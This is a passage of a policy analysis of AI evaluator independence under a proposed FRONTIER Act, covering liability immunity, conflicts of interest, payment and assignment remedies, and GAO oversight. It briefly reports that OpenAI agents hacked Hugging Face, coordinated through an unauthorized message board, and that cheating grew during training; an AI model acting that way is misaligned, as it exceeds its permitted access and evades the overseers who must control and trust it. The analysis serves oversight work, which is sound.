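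The SEC gave in almost at once. On 22 July its staff promised not to recommend action against issuers that left out the ratings during the next six months, and Ford went ahead with its sale. In November, with the rating agencies still refusing, the staff extended the promise "pending further notice" in SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), because public sales would otherwise have stopped. Massachusetts complained that the SEC was undermining Congress's reform. SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* notes that consumer groups were still petitioning for repeal of the letter in January 2023.

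Supporters of immunity can fairly cite this episode as evidence that checkers will refuse work that brings too much liability. But the agencies kept rating bonds and only withheld permission to quote the ratings. That did them little harm, though Ford lost a billion-dollar sale. The agencies also refused together. If one had consented, it might have taken business from the others.

The agencies did keep rating bonds after another increase in liability, when Dodd-Frank made it easier for investors to sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. They had little choice, since they could avoid the liability only by giving up their business. Even so, the episode supports immunity for ordinary negligence more than it supports the FRONTIER Act's immunity for recklessness.

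In 2010 the rating agencies' refusal hurt the companies that needed ratings, which gave those companies strong reason to press the SEC for relief. If AI evaluators all refused to apply for licences, however, the duty to retain an IVO would never begin, and developers could keep releasing models without an assessment. Developers would have a similar reason to seek relief only if the duty had already begun and all the licensed IVOs then withdrew.

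### Ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Liability can also make a checker too pessimistic. An investor might sue over a high rating on a bond that defaults, but is much less likely to sue over a low rating on a bond that turns out fine. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested whether the act had this effect. They used 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of non-financial American companies between January 2006 and May 2012, including 8,019 from after the act.

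They found that:

- the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high as before, once they adjusted for companies' finances and other characteristics;
- the odds of a false warning, which they defined as such a rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, after similar adjustments;
- bond prices fell by an average of 0.65% after a downgrade, compared with 1.02% before the act, which suggests that investors learned less from downgrades, although these are plain averages without adjustments.

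The changes were larger in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition from Fitch and so had more valuable reputations to protect. Dimitrov and his colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered their ratings to protect themselves, not because they had investigated more carefully.

The increase in false warnings depends on the study's adjustments. In the unadjusted figures, false warnings fell from 45% to 39% of ratings as the economy recovered. The sample also contained no bond that defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, either before or after the act, so the study could measure false warnings but not whether liability prevented the more dangerous mistake of missing a failure.

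*The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2015) found more mixed results in about 6,500 rating changes from 2003 to 2014. It separated the financial crisis from the calmer years before it, whereas Dimitrov and his colleagues counted the crisis as part of the period before the act. Downgrades moved prices most during the crisis, so including it in that period could make later downgrades look uninformative.

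Downgrades of non-financial companies were more informative after Dodd-Frank than before the crisis, with the average price fall growing from 0.70% to 1.10%. For banks and other financial companies, which are harder to assess, it shrank from 0.45% to 0.24%. The researchers also found signs that agencies had become reluctant to upgrade bonds.

Frontier AI models are probably more like the banks, because nobody has a reliable way to measure how dangerous they are. An IVO facing lawsuits might find it cheaper to call every model risky than to investigate further. A few extra false alarms would be acceptable if they prevented a mass-casualty attack, but officials would soon learn to ignore an IVO that called every model risky. Immunity wouldn't eliminate this incentive, because the threat of revocation also encourages excessive warnings.

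False alarms also harm the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the act than similar companies without ratings.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had certified that the implants met safety rules. After PIP went into liquidation in 2010, thousands of women sued the certifier.

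TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the breast implants. A French court found it liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it two years later. Hundreds of women then had to return their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a woman's €40,000 claim against the company, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports.

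French courts later ruled against TÜV Rheinland. In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered it to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court reasoned that the company should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. That May, a Paris appeals court found that 2,700 women should receive compensation, according to Cyprus Mail's *French court victims of PIP breast implant scandal should be compensated* (2021).

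German courts never held the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable over PIP breast implants. The company's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

The case supports the complaint that liability is unpredictable, since courts disagreed for a decade about the same certifier and the same implants. The manufacturer had gone into liquidation, which shows why victims want to be able to sue a certifier. The lawsuits didn't put TÜV Rheinland out of business, but it is a large international company, and €39 million would ruin most specialist AI evaluators.

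TÜV Rheinland's main defence would work better for a compliance auditor than for an IVO, because an IVO has to judge the safeguards themselves. The French court's reasoning might also apply to an IVO that had developer records containing evidence of a problem but never compared the figures.

The case can't show whether lawsuits improved certification. Regulators tightened the rules for medical device certifiers after the scandal, so any later improvement might have come from the new rules.

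### Rina and the sinking of a ferry

More than 1,000 people died when the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ship registered in Panama, sank in the Red Sea in February 2006. In 2013, survivors and relatives of the dead sued two companies of the Rina group in Genoa, Italy. They blamed the sinking on Rina's inspection and certification of the ship, which it had carried out under a contract with Panama. Rina claimed that it shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts because it had acted for a sovereign state.

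The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 7 May 2020, fourteen years after the sinking, that this immunity did not prevent the Italian court from hearing the victims' case if that court found that Rina hadn't used public powers. The judges did not decide whether Rina had been careless.

By the same reasoning, an IVO, which couldn't issue orders, wouldn't get immunity just for doing work that a government wanted done. The European ruling doesn't bind American courts, and Congress can grant immunity by statute.

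But an American statute might not protect an IVO abroad. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers claims under federal and state law, but if a model released in the United States contributed to a disaster in France, the victims might sue in a French court under French law. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reports that a court in Toulon awarded compensation to PIP plaintiffs from 14 countries. Victims would have to ask an American court to enforce such a judgment against an IVO with no property in Europe, so that IVO might be able to ignore it more easily than a global accounting firm could.

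### Which claims about immunity hold up

The claim that immunity would make evaluators more lenient has the strongest support. Auditors gave fewer warnings when they became harder to sue, and the comparison between states makes it difficult to attribute the drop to the economy alone. The evidence that this made companies' accounts less accurate is weaker. None of the auditors had complete immunity, so the FRONTIER Act's clause could have a larger effect than any found in these studies.

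Liability can reduce the supply of private checkers' work, as supporters of immunity say, at least when a few firms dominate a market and can refuse together. But large firms can operate without immunity, as auditors and TÜV Rheinland did despite expensive lawsuits. Small nonprofits might not be able to, and no study here tested them.

The evidence on defensive reporting is split. Rating agencies probably became more reluctant to give good news after 2010, but researchers disagree about whether their downgrades became less useful. Park's finding partly supports the argument that holding developers liable can achieve much of what holding evaluators liable would, provided developers can pay for the harm.

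These studies don't show how an evaluator would behave if a single claim could be a hundred times larger than its assets. It might become extremely careful, refuse the work, or ignore the part of the claim it could never pay. The auditors and agencies in the studies mostly faced claims for financial losses that courts knew how to measure, and they had enough clients to survive losing one.

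## Who pays the evaluator, and other conflicts of interest

If the FRONTIER Act made licensed evaluators immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, it would matter a great deal who chose and paid them, and what else they needed from the companies they judged.

### Six kinds of conflict

The most obvious conflict arises when a company chooses and pays its own evaluator. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. Separating payment from results helps, but the rule covers only one assessment at a time, so an evaluator can still expect to lose next year's contract if this year's report is harsh.

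An evaluator that takes no fees may still depend on a developer for access to its unreleased models, which is harder to replace than a donation because no one else can provide it. Donations fund METR, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, lists this among the group's conflicting incentives in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. Several companies let METR use their models free for research even when it isn't evaluating them. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six technology companies, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

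People also move between evaluators and developers. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). The hope of a future job at a developer is more worrying than a past job there, which gives an evaluator knowledge it could hardly get elsewhere. Barnes says that AI companies' "skyrocketing" pay makes it harder for METR to recruit, and the same pay could tempt its staff to leave.

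Friendships can also create conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR's disclosure doesn't show that any particular assessor has a tie that close, but an outsider would find it hard to rule one out.

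Another conflict arises when an evaluator judges work it helped with, or sells services to the company it judges. Apollo Research has stress-tested the training methods OpenAI uses to prevent scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls. If so, Apollo may have to admit that methods it once tested work badly. The conflict is mild because Apollo tried to break the methods and would look good for finding more faults.

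Two other cases are more serious. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two announced a joint business group to help Accenture's corporate clients adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but a damning report on Anthropic's models could drive away Accenture's own customers.

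Donors and leaders may also have a stake in a developer's success. The investor Jaan Tallinn funded a 2025 grant to METR of $120,000, plus $428,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. If he still holds shares, he gains when Anthropic does, although his main interest may well be safety. METR also accepts donations from employees of AI companies, many of whom own shares in their employer. Barnes says METR refuses donations from senior decision-makers and keeps employee donations below half of its funding. That limit is high, because an organisation that got 40% of its money from one company's staff would find it hard to risk upsetting them.

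The sixth conflict arises when the client can delay or edit the findings. Sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also made their terms confidential, so an assessor couldn't freely tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, one of which would give it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use the next day, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored their own safety rules.

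### The $400,000 investigation

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face involved several of these conflicts. OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board that the agents had set up without permission and used to coordinate the attack.

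*California is deciding who may verify AI* reported that METR's investigation of OpenAI used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. Accepting the credits looks bad, but paying for them would also have been awkward, because METR's donors' money would have gone to the company under investigation. The credits were less of a temptation than a fee of the same size, since METR couldn't use them to pay salaries. But they did make METR dependent on OpenAI, because it could not have read the evidence as thoroughly without them.

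METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack to read the transcripts. If both models shared a flaw, METR might have missed the behaviour it was looking for. A rival's model would have avoided that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

The limits on scope probably mattered more than the credits. OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July that the investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how to fix it. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as METR's, disclosed that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that later training had reinforced it. OpenAI didn't use the agreed scope to hide the problem, but no outsider checked that part of its account, which may be the most useful part for predicting whether something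 similar will happen again.

A restriction on scope can also be harder for readers to notice than a redaction. METR opened its report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. It made the same kind of statement about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). These statements are useful and easy for other evaluators to copy, but they can't cover evidence that the evaluator never had a chance to see.

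### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI now offer

After the attack, both companies promised evaluators much deeper access. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

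METR doesn't fit the rule about operational dependence well, since it works in Anthropic's offices and on Anthropic's laptops. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't remove those examiners. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by giving licensed evaluators a legal right to access.

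Anthropic also gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include SecureBio. The company is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models that compete with Anthropic's. Hugging Face could therefore be biased towards harshness rather than leniency.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, an American nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two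 of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Conversations with staff are valuable because employees know which awkward questions an outsider hasn't asked. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion, so an employee with a complaint about management would probably stay silent. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

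| | Payment | Access | Veto | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample contracts, 2025 | Money or credits, never tied to results | Early models, with deeper access for some tests | Yes, through written approval | Assessor must leave out confidential information | After OpenAI's review |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Donations fund METR; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR publishes its assessments |
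| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI provides tools and computing | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Only over findings that rest solely on talks with staff | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | Over results from internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report on released models |
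| AVERI's test of a Google model, 2026 | None | Encrypted, so that neither side saw the other's secrets | Parties agreed beforehand who would get the results | Not needed for the public account of the method | Method only; Google got the findings privately |

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results on it. This restriction is especially important because an internal model may be more capable than any model on sale, and the public won't learn what Transluce found unless OpenAI releases the model or agrees to disclose the result.

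Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A dispute about hiding bad news could therefore go to people who have a legal duty to the company's investors.

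Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the employees it sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds. Even so, an evaluator might avoid nominating its most combative researcher.

The new terms are still clearly better than the 2025 contracts. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers about the limits on their work, and Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures let readers judge how far to trust a favourable report, though they don't remove any conflict of interest.

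### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has tested whether AI evaluators write tougher reports when the client doesn't choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes the best related experiment, which took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

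Gujarat required many factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution board. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee directly, much as a very large developer would hire an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

Working with the board for two years, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly selected 233 for a new system. The other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system:

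- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- auditors got a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent technical staff went back and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements, called back-checks, at factories under the old system to find out how honest ordinary audits were. Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of it, so many auditors had probably made up their figures.

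Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under one system with its reports under the other, so the new rules changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties if the board learned their true emissions. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

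Because the researchers changed several things together, nobody can say how much random assignment, the central pool and the back-checks each contributed to the improvement. Auditors chosen by lottery might still have invented their readings if nobody had checked them. The experiment also began in a thoroughly corrupt market. There is no similar evidence of corruption at METR or Apollo, so a better payment system might improve AI evaluations less than it improved these audits.

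### What would work with five AI companies

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy, because only about five developers would be large enough to need an IVO, whereas Gujarat had to manage payments for hundreds of factories. If a full assessment cost $10 million a year, assessing all five would cost $50 million, and each company's share would be at most about 0.3% of its yearly spending on AI.

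Random assignment would be harder with so few IVOs and developers. Suppose there are three IVOs, and each year an official draws lots separately for each of the five developers. In about 38% of years, at least one IVO would get no work, and a small nonprofit might not survive that. The official could guarantee every IVO at least one developer, or pay a retainer in years without work.

Differences in skill also complicate random assignment. Any certified auditor could measure the smoke from a chimney, but few IVOs would be equally good at every kind of test. Officials could require IVOs to subcontract the tests they are less good at, or draw lots only among the IVOs that can do the work, though a lottery works only if more than one qualifies.

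IVOs would also need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, so a new draw every year would waste much of that work. Assignments of perhaps three years seem more sensible. The developer shouldn't be able to end an assignment early, since it could then threaten the IVO with dismissal again. It would need some right to object to an IVO, for example one that had leaked secrets, but officials could limit the developer to one objection and require written reasons.

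Back-checks could work well for individual tests because a developer can store an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could put the same questions to that copy and should get similar scores. With only five developers, repeating 20% of assessments would mean repeating one a year. Repeating a random 20% of the tests in every assessment would be better, because every IVO would then expect a check.

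The bonus for accuracy would be much harder to copy. A pollution reading is right or wrong, but two honest teams could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the government paid IVOs for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to guess that team's conclusion. A bonus might still make sense for the parts of an assessment that another team can repeat, such as measuring how often a model completed a cyberattack.

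### Comparing the remedies

Brundage has suggested a rule for AI audits in which "auditees can pay but not select". Another remedy is to pay evaluators from a pool funded by a levy, to hide which company's money pays for a particular assessment. But a developer that can choose its evaluator can still reward a lenient one. If officials assign the evaluator, the developer can't do this, even if it pays the bill directly. If Congress adopted only one of these remedies, assignment would probably do more good.

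An official who assigns evaluators could send the harshest one to a company the government dislikes. A lottery would protect developers better. The pool also needs someone to run it. If the developers ran it together, they could underfund it, so a levy should be compulsory and set by a formula. Spending on AI development would be a convenient basis for the levy, because developers would already have to calculate it to determine their tier under the FRONTIER Act.

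The pool could pay for tokens as well as salaries. The law could instead require developers to supply whatever computing an assessment needs, so that free credits would no longer be a favour.

A fixed term without renewal would help even if developers still chose their own evaluators. In its last year, an IVO would have no contract to protect, though it might still want work from the developer's rivals, who could prefer an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. Financial auditing uses a weaker version of this rule. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the lead partner on an American public company's audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. Replacing the whole firm would be difficult if there were only two or three IVOs, because a developer could soon run out of new ones.

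A ban on consulting would need to define the term carefully. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would recommend fixes and then judge whether the developer's response is good enough, so every IVO would to some extent be assessing its own advice. A total ban on advice would make reports less useful. Congress could instead forbid an IVO to take separate payment for designing or installing safeguards at a company it assesses. This rule might well disqualify Goodfire from acting as OpenAI's IVO, but it would still allow Apollo's unpaid recommendations.

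Banning evaluators and their staff from owning shares in AI companies would have few drawbacks if the ban exempted broad investment funds. Donors' conflicts of interest are harder to address. Many AI safety donors made their money in the technology industry, and refusing them all could push evaluators towards taking developers' money. It seems more practical to cap the share of income that comes from donors with a large stake in any one developer, at a level well below METR's 50%.

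Cooling-off periods make a person wait before moving from an evaluator to a company it has assessed, or the other way round. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include them, while California's registry of auditors bars people from taking a job with a client only while they are auditing that client. A year's wait would weaken the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make evaluators less attractive to talented researchers, who already earn less there than at AI companies. Paying people during the wait would be fairer but expensive for a nonprofit.

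Disclosing funding publicly is the easiest remedy. For example, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date in *Funders*. The list includes $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can see that one donor provides much of Epoch's money.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't change anyone's incentives, and it may backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed their interest, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A professional evaluator has more to lose from exaggerating than a volunteer in a laboratory, but the result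 is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The text of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives is stricter on compliance auditors than on IVOs, although IVOs would have the more important and more subjective job. Section 4 bans financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor, and it also bans pay that depends on the results. Section 5, which covers IVOs, contains neither rule.

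The bill's text would therefore allow a developer to offer an IVO $10 million for an assessment and another $5 million if the report was favourable. An Under Secretary would almost certainly forbid this in the licensing rules, but a later Under Secretary could relax those rules without asking Congress. The bill's sponsors could prevent that by repeating two sentences from section 4 in section 5.

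| Remedy | Compliance auditors | IVOs |
|---|---|---|
| No pay that depends on results | Required | Left to regulation |
| No financial interest between evaluator and developer | Required | Left to regulation |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Auditor's report lists its staff's conflicts | Lead assessor certifies that there are none, as regulations define them |
| Reporting of funding sources | Not required | Regulations must require it |
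| Official or random assignment | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Pool funded by a levy | No provision | No provision |
| Fixed terms or rotation | Not required | Left to regulation |
| Ban on consulting | Not required | Left to regulation |
| Cooling-off period | Not required | Left to regulation |

The ban for compliance auditors applies to interests between the developer and the audit organisation, so it doesn't clearly cover an auditor's employee or donor who owns shares in the developer. The auditor's report would have to disclose the employee's conflict but not necessarily the donor's.

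The Under Secretary probably couldn't have officials assign IVOs to developers for the regular assessments. The bill says that the developer "shall retain" an IVO, which implies that the developer picks one. It also doesn't authorize a levy to fund assessments. Congress would have to change the bill to allow either.

The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, which could partly address this problem. An official could send in a second evaluator chosen by lottery, reproducing part of the Gujarat system. But the bill doesn't specify who would pay, and an IVO might resist working for free.

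The requirement that an IVO be independent of the AI industry will also be hard to apply. An IVO that charges fees will get most of its income from that industry. A developer could retain an IVO funded by donations, so METR might avoid this problem, but METR would still need the developer's computing resources. Even if regulators asked only whether an IVO could afford to lose any one client, an IVO with a single client would fail that test, and one with two might as well.

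The bill doesn't require anyone to publish what IVOs tell the government about their funding. A journalist who requested an IVO's list of donors could argue that the bill's freedom of information exemption covers only assessment reports and their supporting materials. The IVO might answer that the list contains confidential business information.

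## How a government audit body can judge independence

The FRONTIER Act leaves most rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, so Congress would need its own way to check whether those rules work. Section 7 of the bill gives that job to the GAO, whose head, the Comptroller General, would report every year to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

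### What section 7 requires

In the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, each report has to cover three subjects:

- the state of the market, including the number of licensed IVOs, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps new ones out;
- how independent IVOs are of the AI industry, and what threatens their independence;
- changes in law or policy that would help keep them independent.

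Section 7 does not define independence or set a test for it, so GAO would have to choose its own definition and test. If GAO criticised an IVO for earning all its fees from one developer, the IVO could answer that it had followed every rule the Under Secretary wrote.

The section also covers independence only from the AI industry, not from the government, which would grant and revoke the licences and may buy developers' models.

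### The first report would come too early

GAO's first report would be due before there was much to judge. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, GAO would have to report within a year, only six months after the deadline for the licensing rules. Developers might not have to retain an IVO until the end of 2028.

| GAO report due | What GAO could examine |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | Licensing rules, applications and perhaps one licence |
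| January 2029 | The first contracts between IVOs and developers, but probably few assessments or none |
| January 2030 | About ten assessment reports, if five developers retained IVOs at the deadline and each IVO reported every six months |

Even in January 2030, GAO might have time to study only the first five of those reports. Its 2003 study of audit firm rotation took a year. For the first IVO report, GAO would spend half the year waiting for the rules.

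An early report could still help, because GAO could point out gaps in the conflict rules before IVOs and developers had built their business around them. But a first report that found no threats to independence would be weak evidence that none existed, and an IVO's supporters might quote it anyway. Congress could avoid this by asking for a market report in the first year and an evaluation of independence only after IVOs had completed two rounds of assessments.

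### What GAO could see

GAO's strongest powers are over government records. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, the Comptroller General can obtain any agency records that GAO needs for its work. If the Commerce Department delayed, the Comptroller General could send a written request, which Commerce would have 20 days to answer. If Commerce still withheld the records, the Comptroller General could report this to the President and Congress, and sue 20 days after the report.

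Commerce would have many records useful to GAO, including IVOs' licence applications, funding reports and assessments, developers' replies, and reports of safety incidents. Its files would include the results of IVOs' audits of their own staff only if the rules required IVOs to submit them. The bill's exemption from freedom of information requests wouldn't stop GAO from seeing these files, because it restricts what the public can demand.

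However, GAO can't sue for a record if the President or the White House budget director certifies both that the government could withhold it from the public under the exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. An administration could try to use this to withhold memos about why the Under Secretary revoked one IVO's licence but not another's.

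GAO has much less power over private organisations. It can subpoena an organisation's records only if a law or the organisation's own agreement gives it access. Section 5 of the bill gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General the right to see an IVO's supporting materials, but neither section 5 nor section 7 extends that right to GAO. If the Under Secretary had asked for an IVO's test logs, GAO could read Commerce's copy. Otherwise, GAO would need the IVO's cooperation to see them, as it would for contracts, emails and drafts.

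A separate law lets GAO evaluate any government programme on its own initiative. That would cover how the Under Secretary runs licensing, but not an IVO, which is a private organisation.

Congress solved this problem for COVID-19 aid with a law, in the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers*, that lets GAO copy records and interview staff at private entities that received the aid. Section 7 could include a similar clause. The Under Secretary might also be able to fix part of the problem without Congress by requiring every licence applicant to agree to give GAO its records. That agreement would be enforceable because GAO can subpoena records that an organisation has agreed to provide. The requirement wouldn't cover developers, which don't need licences.

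GAO can also interview people and send surveys, but people outside government can usually decline to answer. In its 2003 study, 74 of the 97 audit firms with the most public clients replied, while the response rate among smaller firms was 30% or lower. With only four IVOs, one refusal would leave GAO without answers from a quarter of them.

### Turning the Yellow Book into indicators

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, sets independence rules for people who audit government bodies and programmes, and lists seven threats to independence. These rules wouldn't bind IVOs unless the Under Secretary adopted them, but GAO could use them to judge whether IVOs are independent. The last column of the table applies each threat to AI evaluators.

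| Threat | Example in the Yellow Book | Possible indicator for an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Undue dependence on one client's income; job talks with the client | Largest client's share of income, including free computing; staff who join a client |
| Self-review | Auditing a system the auditor designed | Payments for designing safeguards that the IVO later assessed |
| Bias | Strong political, ideological or social convictions | Staff and board members' ties to groups that campaign for or against AI companies |
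| Familiarity | A long association; close relatives in senior jobs at the client | Years the same lead assessor has worked on one developer |
| Undue influence | Outside limits on the work; threats to replace the auditor over its findings | Refused requests for access; findings softened between draft and final report; contracts that end after a harsh report |
| Management participation | Writing the client's plan to fix its problems | IVO staff who draft the developer's reply to their own report |
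| Structural | An auditor that works under the officials it audits | Rarely relevant to a private firm, but important if a government laboratory wanted a licence |

Auditors have to weigh these threats individually and together. The threat that remains after safeguards is acceptable only if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor was independent. If no safeguard can reduce the threat to that level, the auditor should normally refuse the job or stop work.

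Softened findings are probably the most revealing indicator, because they show what an IVO did under pressure rather than only what might have tempted it. They are also hard to detect, because the bill requires IVOs to keep their reports and supporting materials for five years but doesn't mention drafts. Some changes are justified, since a developer may point out that the assessor misread a log, so GAO would have to check whether the file contained new evidence for each change. The licensing rules could make this much easier by requiring IVOs to keep their drafts and record the reason for every change.

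When assessors leave to work for AI developers, GAO should compare how many joined the developer they had assessed with how many joined its rivals. If three went to the developer they had assessed and none to a rival, GAO should worry about the evaluator's independence. If they had spread out across the industry, better pay would be the simpler explanation.

Repeat engagements are weaker evidence that an evaluator lacks independence. In GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the average audit firm had worked for the same Fortune 1000 company for about 22 years. Around 79% of the large audit firms and companies that GAO surveyed thought that changing firms made a failed audit more likely in the first few years, because the new auditor doesn't yet know the business. A new IVO would also need time to learn a developer's training methods.

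The management threat is hard to apply to IVOs because the bill requires them to recommend corrective actions. It seems acceptable for an IVO to recommend a better biology filter, but not to write the developer's 14-day reply and then give an opinion on whether that reply was adequate.

How often IVOs check for conflicts also matters. According to GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, GAO asks its analysts and auditors to confirm their independence every two weeks. An IVO's lead assessor would have to do so only when signing an assessment report, perhaps twice a year, and could start and finish job talks with a developer between reports.

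### How much income from one client is too much

The Yellow Book has no figure for "undue dependence" on a client, but the international ethics code for accountants limits fees from a client of particular public interest, such as a listed company, to 15% of the audit firm's total fees (International Federation of Accountants, *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code*).

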